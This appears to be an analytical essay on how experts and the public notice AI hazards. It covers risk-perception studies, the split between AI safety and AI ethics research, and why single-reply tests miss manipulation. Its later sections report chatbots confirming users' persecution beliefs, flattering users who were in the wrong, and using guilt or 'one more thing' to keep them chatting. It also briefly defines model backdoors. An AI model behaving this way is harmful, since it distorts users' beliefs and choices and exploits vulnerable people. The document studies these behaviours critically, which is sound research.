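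But the grass became contaminated again. The scientists had based their model on alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't take it up. The hills have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays mobile, so the grass took it up, sheep ate the grass, and the cycle repeated. The restrictions, which at first covered about 9,000 farms across the United Kingdom, did not end completely until 2012.

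The farmers were better placed than the scientists to judge other matters, because they knew the sheep and the land. Scientists tested whether a mineral called bentonite could lock up the caesium by spreading it on hillside plots and fencing sheep in on each one. The farmers pointed out that these sheep were used to roaming open hills and would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the trials for the reason the farmers had given.

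The farmers also saw hazards in the official response. Scientists advised them to keep their lambs until the contamination fell. But a hill farm has little valley grass, so keeping the lambs on it risked starving the flock, and the lamb sale was the farm's main income for the year. Even a careful assessment limited to the danger of eating contaminated meat would have missed these hazards. A decade later, radiation experts, farmers and other groups discussed alternatives such as clean feed and a pigment that keeps sheep from absorbing caesium. One objection, which probably wouldn't have occurred to a radiation specialist, was that such measures would hurt the lamb's reputation as an organic product.

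Hill farmers are experts on hill sheep, though they lack the credentials, so this case doesn't show that the public in general sees what experts miss. A random sample of Britons wouldn't have known that the fences were a bad idea. Knowing about sheep also doesn't make someone right about everything else. Many of the farmers accused the scientists of conspiring with a government that wanted to undermine hill farming, and being right about the fences is no evidence for that. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the farmers might be a delivery driver whom software has managed for years, or someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every evening for months.

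### Rating a list and making one

The farmers found hazards that were not on the scientists' list. Participants in a psychometric study can't do this, because the researchers supply the list. Someone who rates 30 technologies has no way to add another, and Lichtenstein and colleagues chose their 41 causes of death from those with yearly statistics, leaving out obscure ones. Two groups could agree perfectly on all 30 ratings while both overlooked the same hazard. (The same circle of psychologists did once test whether people notice that a list of faults is incomplete, using diagrams of why a car won't start.)

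The distinction between overlooking a hazard and giving it little weight matters more for AI than for causes of death, because the list of AI hazards is still growing. Researchers who ask people how worried they are about deepfakes also tell them that deepfakes are a hazard. The answers can show how much weight people give the hazard, but not whether they would have thought of it themselves.

### Imagining a failure or reading about one

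*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Carnegie Mellon University, used both kinds of question. It covered 12 failure modes from the 2025 study of 499 incidents, which was by several of the same researchers. Failure modes are recurring ways that AI systems, or the people who make and use them, go wrong. For each one, the researchers wrote two short scenarios, many of them adapted from reported incidents. All 24 scenarios involved a fictional chatbot called Waso, so that opinions about ChatGPT would not affect the answers.

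In August 2025, 960 Americans took the survey, and each was given one scenario. Half read only what someone was using Waso for, such as finding a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy. They described something that could go wrong and said how likely it was. The other half also read what did go wrong. In the recipe scenario, Waso suggested a recipe with a cereal containing nuts and gave no warning. This half rated how likely that was in real life. Everyone then described a possible consequence.

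Of the participants who had to imagine the failure, 27.8% described poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% described hallucination. Participants rarely raised malicious use or the way developers collect and use data, which were the two most common contributing factors in the 499 incidents. Li and colleagues think people notice the failures they can see in the output. Most of these participants had seen plenty of output, since 93% used generative AI.

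Survey participants were each asked for one thing that could go wrong, so their answers show what came to mind most readily, which is narrower than what they know. A participant who wrote "it might make something up" may have known about voice cloning but thought of hallucination first. The survey therefore can't show that the public doesn't know about fraud.

The scenarios also gave most participants little reason to think of misuse. Only two of the 24 were designed around it, so about 40 of the 480 people in the imagining half would have read one. Those people read only that a school class was using Waso to write short stories or that a newspaper allowed its writers to use it. The other scenarios were about planning a trivia night, looking for something to do at the weekend or asking about a sick dog. Li and colleagues note a related weakness, that participants in most scenarios had to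 imagine themselves as Waso's users. People may not readily picture themselves as the danger, so they could have overlooked misuse.

The half who read about a failure responded differently, tending to rate failures in how people use AI as more likely than other kinds. Everyone who read that students were generating their essays with Waso thought it very likely, but only one person said the same of a scenario in which Waso answered a request for a summary with gibberish. "Use" here covers a lot besides fraud, including lawyers filing AI-written text without checking it. Still, the failures that people most often came up with themselves were not the ones that readers found most likely. People apparently recognise some hazards that they don't readily think of.

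The details of a scenario also changed which consequences people thought of. The nut-free recipe and a trivia question about African countries both illustrate a lapse of common sense, but participants thought of bodily injury for the recipe and false beliefs for the trivia question, largely regardless of whether they had read what went wrong. Before showing them any scenario, Li and colleagues asked participants for their general opinion of AI's impact, and 42.9% wrote only good things. The others mostly mentioned broad effects on society, such as lost jobs (12.8%), environmental damage (11.6%) and a decline in creativity or critical thinking (10.4%).

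The sample may also understate how much the wider public thinks about data practices. The few participants who didn't use generative AI raised them more often than users did, and one described the technology as built on theft and plagiarism. Some people may avoid AI for this reason, and a survey that mostly attracts users would miss them. Li and colleagues note that 85% of their participants had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew Research Center survey.

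The public also mentioned problems that the researchers' categories lacked. To classify the answers, Li and colleagues had to add four kinds of failure, including over-reliance and badly written prompts, and several consequences, including trouble at school or work for using AI where it isn't allowed. Failing a course for this is a real harm, but a list built from incidents is unlikely to include it.

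The experts in the study didn't all see the same failures either. Li and colleagues recruited eight specialists in responsible AI to check the 24 scenarios, with four specialists checking each one. For three scenarios, at least two of the four disagreed with the research team about what kind of failure it showed. One of the three was the trivia question, in which Waso insists that no African country starts with K.

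### Same people, different questions

*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) shows most clearly how much the question matters, because the same people answered several questions about the same use of AI. The researchers surveyed 295 Americans of varied ages and ethnic backgrounds. They described a current AI system and a more capable one from five to ten years in the future, and asked participants to list tasks for each. Each participant then picked the task that AI would change most. The researchers then asked, about that task alone, what harm might follow from misuse, what harm might follow if the AI performed badly, and what people would gain or lose if nobody ever developed it.

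When asked about misuse, 12.9% of participants (about 38 people) gave an answer that the researchers classed as manipulation, compared with 1.0% (about three people) when asked about poor performance. Physical harm was more common in answers about poor performance (23.7%) than in answers about misuse (12.9%). The same people answered both questions about the same tasks they had chosen, so neither expertise nor background can explain the change.

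The exact percentages are less certain than the contrast. Three of the researchers classified 80 participants' answers by hand and had GPT-4 classify the rest, with moderate to substantial agreement between model and humans. They also used the manipulation label broadly, applying it to an answer about people losing control over important data and ideas, which needn't involve manipulation. But such errors could hardly explain the difference between three people and 38.

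Neither question fits system-driven manipulation well. A companion chatbot that persuades a lonely user to stay online isn't performing badly, at least by its maker's standards, and nobody is misusing it. Mun and colleagues' question about misuse also covered unintended consequences, so a participant could have mentioned such a chatbot there, but most people would read the question and think of someone with bad intentions. A survey with only these two prompts might record almost no concern about AI systems that steer their users, even among people who would recognise the problem at once.

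Mun and colleagues compared the answers with harms that experts had described in published work. The lay participants added distrust of AI, distrust of institutions and stalled progress. One worried, for example, that failures of medical AI would make patients trust their doctors less. Experts more often discussed environmental costs and the labour of the people who prepare data for AI systems.

How new the public's additions are depends on which expert list they are compared with. The MIT repository has a vague entry on damage to institutions, which comes close to the public's concern about distrust of them. The lay participants' version is more useful in one respect, because it describes how the damage could happen. A hospital could test this by checking whether patients who hear about an AI error become less likely to follow their doctor's advice.

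The gap on the environment may not have lasted. In *Particip-AI*, fewer than 2% of participants mentioned environmental harm in answer to either question about the harms of developing AI. In Li and colleagues' survey, 11.6% mentioned it unprompted. Part of the increase may come from the questions, since people are more likely to think of data centres when asked about AI's impact in general than when asked about misuse of a translation app. But Li and colleagues note that earlier research had not found the environment to be a main public concern, and they suspect that media coverage has raised awareness.

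In any comparison of this kind, some of the difference between experts and the public may also come from how long each group had and the format of the task. Participants in *Particip-AI* spent a median of 25 minutes on all the questions, and each considered one use of AI, whereas experts writing a taxonomy can read the literature for months and add hazards they first missed. Neither survey gave a group of experts the same task as the public. Rowe and Wright similarly found that demographics could account for differences in earlier studies.

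### What people notice and what they weigh

How often people mention a hazard doesn't show how serious they think it is. In *Particip-AI*, about a third of participants described economic harm from misuse, and they rated its impact at 5.4 on an eight-point scale, on average. Only 2% described harm to scientific or environmental progress, but they gave it an average of 7.5, the highest rating of any group of harms. That average is unreliable because it comes from about six people. A company that ranked hazards by how often survey participants mentioned them would put harm to scientific or environmental progress near the bottom.

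People can also name a serious harm and still want the technology. In *Particip-AI*, 83% of participants thought AI should be developed for the task they had picked. Their ratings of the severity of harms from developing it had no statistically clear effect on this answer. The strongest predictor was the harms they expected from not developing it. These participants had noticed the hazards and decided that other things mattered more, though Mun and colleagues note that answers about not developing AI may partly reflect people's general attitude towards it.

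The dispute over nuclear power is of the same kind. Both sides knew about the hazard, so a longer list of hazards or a better brainstorming session wouldn't have settled it. In the Cumbrian case, by contrast, the scientists had not thought about how fencing would affect hill sheep, but would have learned this by listening to the farmers.

Most of the differences over AI are harder to classify. The public seems to recognise malicious use but not to bring it up readily, at least when asked about using a chatbot for homework or recipes. There is a better case that many users haven't noticed the hazard in data practices, because they see only what the system produces. But one answer per person is weak evidence, and the non-users' answers suggest that some of the public is well aware of it.

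Neither survey was designed to find out whether people notice a chatbot that steers its own user. None of the 24 Waso scenarios involves a companion chatbot. One participant in Li and colleagues' survey wrote about using chatbots "as companions and for emotional support" and credited AI with curing psychological problems. Li and colleagues cite this answer as a sign that some participants use AI in ways that reflect a failure mode, but the participant gave it as an example of what AI does well. The participant may be right, but someone who sees chatbot companionship as a benefit is unlikely to mention it when a survey asks what could go wrong.

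## How does a researcher's discipline shape what they look for?

An engineer who trains language models and a sociologist who interviews delivery drivers both count as AI experts in comparisons between experts and the public, but they would probably list different hazards. One reason is that they know different things. Another is that their disciplines give them different ways to show that a hazard is real, and a hazard that nobody can easily demonstrate tends to stay a vague worry.

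### From suspicion to published result

Suppose two researchers both suspect that programmers who rely on AI coding assistants lose the ability to work without them. The first is a machine-learning researcher. Her field usually studies the model, and its evidence is usually a score on a fixed set of test questions that other groups can also run. So she measures how often the assistant explains its code and how often it only gives the answer. Within a few months she has the kind of result that her field's conferences accept. But because she measured the assistant and not the programmers, her result can't show that any of them have lost skills.

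The second researcher, a psychologist, studies the programmers. He needs approval from an ethics board, a company that will let him test its staff repeatedly, and perhaps two years. If the programmers' skills decline, he can show a harm that the first researcher could only suspect, though he may not know which feature of the assistant caused it.

Neither researcher has been careless, but each one's choice of what to study largely determined what would count as evidence, which method to use, and who would publish the result and how soon. Later researchers start from what others have published, so hazards with an easy, accepted test get tested more.

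The psychologist can also miss hazards, such as backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model, for example through its training data, so that the model misbehaves when a certain phrase appears. Watching ordinary users, even for years, would probably never reveal one.

Johnson (2026) goes further in *Measuring the Machine*, arguing that benchmarks help create what they seem only to measure. One can reject that claim and still think that researchers mostly find the hazards their instruments can detect.

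### Nuclear waste and toxic chemicals

The evidence that experts disagree by field is decades old. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, compared the views of 1,011 American scientists and engineers on nuclear power and its waste. Life scientists saw more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who hadn't consented. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private laboratories.

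*Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, 1991) describes what appears to be the same survey. The researchers posted questionnaires to 1,513 members of a scientific association in Colorado and New Mexico, and two thirds replied. On a scale from 1 (extreme risk) to 5 (no risk), the scientists rated permanent storage of nuclear waste at 3.16 on average, compared with 2.26 for the public. But the scientists disagreed among themselves, as 25% saw a lot of risk or extreme risk and 43% saw slight risk or none.

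The differences between fields were statistically significant, but in a sample this large even small differences can be. Given how widely the scientists' answers varied, two groups of 500 would need to differ by only about 0.13 points on that scale to reach the usual threshold for significance, which is a seventh of the gap between scientists and the public. The direction of the differences is therefore better evidence than their significance.

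Toxicologists' views differ by employer, even though they share a discipline. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive toxicology*, surveyed members of the American professional society for toxicologists and found differences between those in industry, academia and government. The members were also sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effects on people.

Later surveys found much the same elsewhere. In Britain, according to *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, toxicologists in industry had more favourable attitudes towards chemicals than those in academia. When the toxicologists read technical summaries of animal studies, they disagreed considerably about how toxic the chemicals were. In Canada, *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) found that toxicologists' technical judgements varied with their affiliation, gender and general worldview.

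These surveys can't show that working for a chemical company changes anyone's mind, because people who already think chemicals are fairly safe may be more willing to take the job. As in the psychometric studies, the researchers supplied the hazards, so the answers are weak evidence of which ones experts would overlook.

### What AI researchers think of studying people

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked AI safety and ethics researchers about their methods, surveying 93 and interviewing 17. Of the survey respondents, 32 worked in technical fields, 26 in sociotechnical fields such as psychology and human-computer interaction, 25 in governance, and 10 in normative fields such as philosophy. The normative group was too small for most statistical comparisons.

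Sociotechnical researchers collect data from people more often than technical and governance researchers do, and they would like to do more of it than the other two groups would. But researchers in every field value such studies more than they practise them. Technical and sociotechnical researchers differ less in what they would like to do than in what they actually do (the test statistics were 2.69 and 4.19), so lack of interest can't fully explain why technical researchers collect such data less often.

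Respondents then rated, on a five-point scale, how useful several methods were for each of four risks: lost programming skills, the decline of minority languages, biased decisions in courts and hospitals, and human extinction. For a serious risk that already exists, sociotechnical researchers rated methods involving people 0.74 points higher than other methods. Technical researchers also preferred methods involving people, but the gap was 0.32 points smaller, at about 0.4 points. The gap was also 0.33 points smaller for future risks. If these two effects add up, technical researchers rated methods involving people almost no higher than other methods for understanding extinction.

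The fields did not clearly differ on how serious the four risks were, although governance researchers thought them more imminent. They disagreed mainly about how to investigate a risk, which fits the idea that disciplines affect the search for hazards through their methods. But this survey, too, gave respondents the risks rather than asking them to name their own.

Respondents also rated obstacles to doing research with people, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time came first at 2.6, followed by funding at 2.3 and access to participants at 1.8. Technical and governance researchers both rated uncertainty about how to do such studies at 1.9, compared with 0.87 for sociotechnical researchers. Technical researchers also had more trouble with ethics approval.

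Worries about publication (1.0) and careers (0.93) ranked near the bottom, which counts against the theory that researchers avoid methods their field won't publish. The interviews fit the theory better. One doctoral student, whose adviser cared only about benchmarks, planned to "shoehorn in" the important questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A technical researcher feared that colleagues would dismiss studies of people as "'woman' research".

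Cost may explain much of what the theory attributes to publishers. One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. Another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. At those prices, one study with people costs as much as 300 computational papers, so computational work would be the safer choice even for a researcher who didn't fear rejection.

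Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring AI safety and ethics together. About 71% of respondents were academics and only seven worked in industry. The interviewees had volunteered, and ten of the 17 had experience of research with people or something similar. Bo and colleagues think they missed the strongest sceptics and that the true differences between fields are therefore larger than they found. That seems likely, but the survey can't show how much larger.

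### Two literatures

Research on AI hazards has two main branches. AI ethics deals mostly with harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination and lost privacy. AI safety deals more with highly capable systems that people might misuse or fail to control. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and the websites of selected laboratories and researchers. The table gives examples of what they found only or mostly in one set.

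| | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Racial disparities; facial recognition; automated decisions that people can't contest; data collection without consent; management by algorithm | AI agents that improve themselves or collude; tampering with the reward signal that trains an agent; backdoors; written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer |
| Remedies | Involving affected people in design; fairness for people who belong to several disadvantaged groups; openness about how institutions use AI | Tracing a model's internal computations; monitoring its written reasoning; removing things it has learned ("unlearning") |

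AI safety and AI ethics overlap more than the table suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list unlearning among the methods exclusive to safety, but later cite a paper about it from an ethics conference. Both fields also study flawed benchmarks, weak governance, unexplained decisions and, increasingly, malicious use.

AI safety and AI ethics papers differ in their evidence as well as their topics. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted 2,182 as safety and 4,226 as ethics. Automated measurements appear in 94% of the safety papers and 69% of the ethics papers. Ethics papers are about nine times as likely as safety papers to include data from participants (9.8% compared with 1.1%), though about nine in ten ethics papers include none. They are also more likely to include evidence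 from systems in use (4.8% compared with 0.8%).

Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Part of this difference comes from Silva and Oduro's definition of such harm, which does not include catastrophic risk by itself. An abstract about preventing human extinction could therefore be counted as not mentioning harm to people.

More surprisingly, they found that safety researchers publish little on catastrophe itself at these conferences. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about deceptive models, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or methods for keeping an untrustworthy AI under control. Another 72% are about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. The 1.3% probably understates researchers' concern about catastrophe, because much safety research appears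 outside conferences and many people who interpret models do so with catastrophe in mind. Still, it suggests that researchers choose what to study based on the methods available as well as what they say they fear.

### Who works with whom

AI safety and AI ethics researchers can specialise and still share what they learn, for instance by writing papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined how often they do so in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and labelled each by whether it contained terms from a safety list, an ethics list, or both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations were between people in the same category.

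But 51% of those regular contributors were in the mixed category because their work contained terms from both lists, so the two communities are less separate than the 83% suggests.

Roytburg and Miller also found that only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher are within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled at random. This is better evidence of separation than the fields' dependence on a few people for contact. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety to ethics, but the figure is still 53% with shuffled labels, so most of that dependence arises because a few researchers write with a great many others.

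Co-authorship data leave out researchers who read each other's work without writing together, but citations show only a little more contact between the ethics and safety fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field. They classed 95.4% of all papers as "disengaged" from the other field, but that term is harsh for papers with no reason to discuss it, such as a facial recognition paper that doesn't mention self-improving agents. Only 59 papers both engaged with the other field in depth and combined its concerns with their own.

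Money and shared beliefs help keep the groups apart. Silva and Oduro draw on research by Ahmed and colleagues (2023), who describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with common views on what matters and how to find out about it. Its members share methods and a commitment to preventing catastrophe, and their sources of funding overlap. Nobody appears to have studied AI ethics as closely in this way, so it is hard to say whether AI safety is unusual in these respects.

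### What companies study

AI researchers' topics seem to vary with their employers, as the toxicologists' views did. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Company researchers increasingly focused on work before a model's release, such as testing it and training it to behave as intended. Universities had come to do almost all of the research on ethics and bias.

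Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for what happens after release, including persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and invented facts. Only 4% of company papers mentioned these topics. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company gains little by publishing evidence that its product is addictive. They also note that companies' occasional risk reports deal almost exclusively with malicious users and leave out harm from the companies' own pursuit of profit.

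Incentives can't explain everything, though, because the figure for universities was only 6%. University researchers don't sell chatbots, but they lack the conversation logs, safety reports and usage data that companies keep. Some of the gap may also come from the search, which would miss a study of persuasion that used another word for it. The figures are also getting old. Bo and colleagues note that companies have very recently begun to publish studies of how people use their models, including one on emotional wellbeing among ChatGPT users.

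### The case for staying in one's field

Researchers on both sides can defend their priorities. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that nobody can test a civilisation-wide disaster by letting it happen. In most AI research, a model that behaves well 99.9% of the time would be excellent, but that average is not reassuring if the remaining 0.1% includes something irreversible. A catastrophe that has never happened also has no victims to interview and no entry in an incident database, so safety researchers have to rely on models' behaviour in tests, their internal workings and theory.

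This argument justifies using indirect evidence, but that evidence should be checked unusually strictly, because a field that can't learn from disasters needs such checks more than most. In a pilot that Navaie coded alone, none of ten papers on aligning AI with human values cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its main claim, though ten papers is a very small sample.

Ethics researchers reply that talent, money and attention are limited, so if funders direct them to speculative disasters, people whom AI systems already harm will have to wait. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. It is persuasive where the two fields compete for the same funds, though a grant to a safety researcher doesn't necessarily come out of an ethics budget. Engineers, in turn, complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to tell them what to change in a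 model.

Specialisation is also efficient, because machine-learning researchers don't all have to spend years learning to run clinical trials. Bo and colleagues don't ask for that. Some of their interviewees already complain about badly designed experiments with people, and requiring such experiments in every safety paper would produce more bad ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that separate fields can pursue independent lines of inquiry, which a forced merger might dilute.

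### When nobody owns the hazard

Dividing the work is unsafe when nobody has the methods, data and reason to study a particular hazard, or when the results don't reach people who can act on them.

Developers add safeguards such as toxic-language filters to make language models safer, but several studies have found that these measures harm some users, especially speakers of African American English. Silva and Oduro found that researchers had framed and published these studies as ethics research. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. A safety engineer who searched her own field's literature for side effects could easily miss this hazard, even though other researchers had named it and tested for it.

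Even if the engineer finds the studies, her company may have no rule requiring it to respond. Silva and Oduro report that most leading developers' safety frameworks set no threshold at which discriminatory behaviour triggers extra precautions. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. More generally, *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, an earlier review of research on risk, states that "whoever controls the definition of risk controls the rational solution".

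System-driven manipulation is more likely to fail the first condition. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list emotional over-reliance on AI under ethics research and sycophancy under safety research. The pleading companion chatbot falls between the two, as it does between the MIT domains. An ethics researcher might assume that safety researchers test for such behaviour, while a safety researcher might leave loneliness and dependence to psychologists.

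A full study of the hazard would also need resources that a single group rarely has. A machine-learning researcher can record what the chatbot writes when someone says goodbye, but not whether that person is worse off a year later. A psychologist could follow users for a year, but would usually have to rely on what they remember or choose to share of their conversations. The company has the conversations, but it earns more when people keep talking.

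## Why is manipulation through interaction so easy to miss?

Manipulation gets so little study partly because of how work is divided between fields, but even a team with every method and all the data it wanted could easily miss it. Most tests of language models are designed to catch bad answers, but a chatbot can steer its user without giving any answer that a tester would mark as bad, and the user may find it helpful.

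### Tests score one answer at a time

Most benchmarks for generative AI score independent question-answer pairs, as *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury et al., 2025) points out. This works for insults and factual errors, which a grader can usually recognise in a single reply. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang et al., 2025) describes two ways such tests can miss manipulation. Each reply may be harmless alone but the pattern harmful when repeated over a long conversation, or the behaviour may appear only after several exchanges. For example, when chatbots claim to have feelings or a relationship with the user, they tend to do so later in the conversation.

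Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They wanted to find conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models read and rate the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

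In one group of conversations, many lasting 30 to 50 exchanges or more, users suspected that someone was watching or persecuting them. Claude agreed, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. The users then built a larger conspiracy theory on each confirmation. Most of the conversation groups that risked creating false beliefs escalated like this. When users asked for moral verdicts or for messages to send, they came back for one verdict or script after another, but the risk usually stayed level.

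A grader who saw "CONFIRMED" in reply to a claim about government surveillance would probably object. But a tester would first have to write the 30 messages that led up to that reply, and few test sets contain anything like that.

But manipulation doesn't always take long. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,160 Americans chatted with an AI companion for either five or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The promise of "one more thing" then kept both groups chatting for about the same time. Testing a single reply would have caught this tactic if testers had thought to type a goodbye. Users say goodbye quite often. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer datasets.

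Reviews of safety tests confirm that few of them study people. Weidinger and colleagues reviewed every safety evaluation of generative AI they knew of, up to 10 October 2023, and found that the tests seldom covered anything beyond the system itself. Three quarters of the evaluations tested text, four evaluations tested audio and none tested video. Even the 83 evaluations of how social groups are misrepresented repeated one another, with 14 covering bias about men's and women's occupations.

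That review is three years old and covers only what its authors and reviewers had come across. But Ibrahim and colleagues draw on it and a later review of public safety datasets to conclude, similarly, that most evaluations score single replies to prompts written by researchers. In most of those that involve people or longer conversations, a tester poses as someone with bad intentions and tries to get harmful output from the model. Neither kind of test covers someone who asks for advice about their marriage every evening. However, they report that a small but growing number of studies use real chat logs or simulated users. They also cite a count in which about 9% of papers at two leading AI conferences between 2021 and 2023 involved data from human participants for any purpose.

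### People like being agreed with

Companies learn about many faults from complaints, but someone manipulated by a chatbot may see nothing to complain about. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found this with flattering advice.

The researchers first measured how often 11 language models endorsed users' past or planned actions. Human advisers had endorsed the action in 39% of ordinary requests for advice, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the user to be in the wrong. They endorsed the action in 47% of statements about dubious acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The Decoder highlighted one person who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins.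 The top Reddit commenter explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues summarise these results by saying that AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure seems to be the average of the three gaps in percentage points, since the humans endorsed nobody in the Reddit set, and no rate can be 49% higher than zero. The measure also excludes replies that took no clear side, which left a median of 885 out of 3,027 replies per model for the advice requests. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, the models still endorsed far more than humans did when the researchers counted the unclear replies in other ways.

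The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people each described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and the other to treat it as unreasonable.

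| Average effect of agreement, on seven-point scales | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. Yet participants rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chats they were 13% more willing to come back with similar questions. They often called the agreeable chatbot "objective" or "fair". People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI system rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much.

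The experiments had no neutral chatbot, partly because participants tended to take neutral replies as agreement. In the live chats, the critical版 version was told to treat what people had done as "unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore come from harsh criticism making people contrite, rather than from agreement making them stubborn. People's preference for the agreeable version is also not very surprising, and a gentler critic might have done better. Nobody had established who was in the wrong in the live chats, so some participants may have been right to feel more justified. The experiments also measured only what people said or wrote within minutes of the exchange. They are good evidence that a chatbot's stance changes how people judge their own conduct, but weaker evidence of how much harm ordinary flattery does.

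Companion apps can also influence users without prompting complaints. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,137 adults read one of the farewell exchanges and rated the app. On a scale from 0 to 100, intent to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the chatbot pleaded that it needed the user, and 74 after it grabbed the user's arm in role-play. After "one more thing", the average was 43, and people were no more inclined to warn others than after the neutral farewell. Yet in the earlier experiment this tactic had kept people chatting longest, for an average of 98 seconds compared with 16 after a plain goodbye. When asked directly, people recognised it as somewhat manipulative. A company that relied on complaints and cancellations to find manipulative tactics would probably remove the pleading and arm-grabbing but keep "one more thing".

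Some users never realise that anything went wrong. Sharma and colleagues found users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had supported, such as by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Most of them still held the belief. Users who had sent Claude's words to a partner or relative were more likely to see the problem, and some wrote back that "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of false beliefs taking hold in 0.048% of conversations, and of actions that users regretted or that didn't fit their values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because the method detects such harm only if the user gives a sign of it in the same conversation. The researchers found no cases of someone adopting a moral judgement that was not their own, but it is hard to imagine what a user could write that would reveal one.

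### It depends on who is talking

A reply such as "trust your instincts" is harmless to someone choosing a carpet but dangerous to someone who believes the neighbours are spying on them. Standard test sets can't distinguish these cases because they are designed for what Ibrahim and colleagues call a "universal" user. Real users differ in age, knowledge and state of mind, and models respond to these differences. In studies Ibrahim and colleagues cite, models gave more toxic replies to African American English than to standard American English, and how often they refused dangerous requests varied with who the user seemed to be.

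The Claude data suggest that the risk varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort users' beliefs, judgements or actions, as did about 5% of those on health. For software development, which accounts for about 40% of Claude's use, the figure was under 1%. A tester who samples conversations in proportion to use will therefore spend much of their time on code.

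Severe cases are rarer still. Sharma and colleagues rated the potential for false beliefs as severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A tester who read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations would have a 47% chance of finding none, and would need to read about 3,900 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 severe cases a day. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. The more vulnerable the user, the more likely the conversation was to be risky in other ways.

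These rates are less certain than they look. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, and a Claude model did the rating. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a model that rated everything as mild would pass that check for every conversation that wasn't severe. False alarms also matter more when severe cases are this rare. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, those errors would account for about 750 of the roughly 1,140 severe cases. The contrast between conversations about relationships and those about software is probably more reliable than either rate alone.

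### Nothing has broken

Engineers traditionally assess safety by asking how each part of a system could fail. As Weidinger and colleagues explain, this approach comes from industries that handle dangerous materials in confined settings, and it suits them better than it suits software that people use in many different ways. A sycophantic chatbot can pass this kind of inspection because it writes clearly, its filters block abuse, its memory feature recalls the right facts about the user, and it answers the question.

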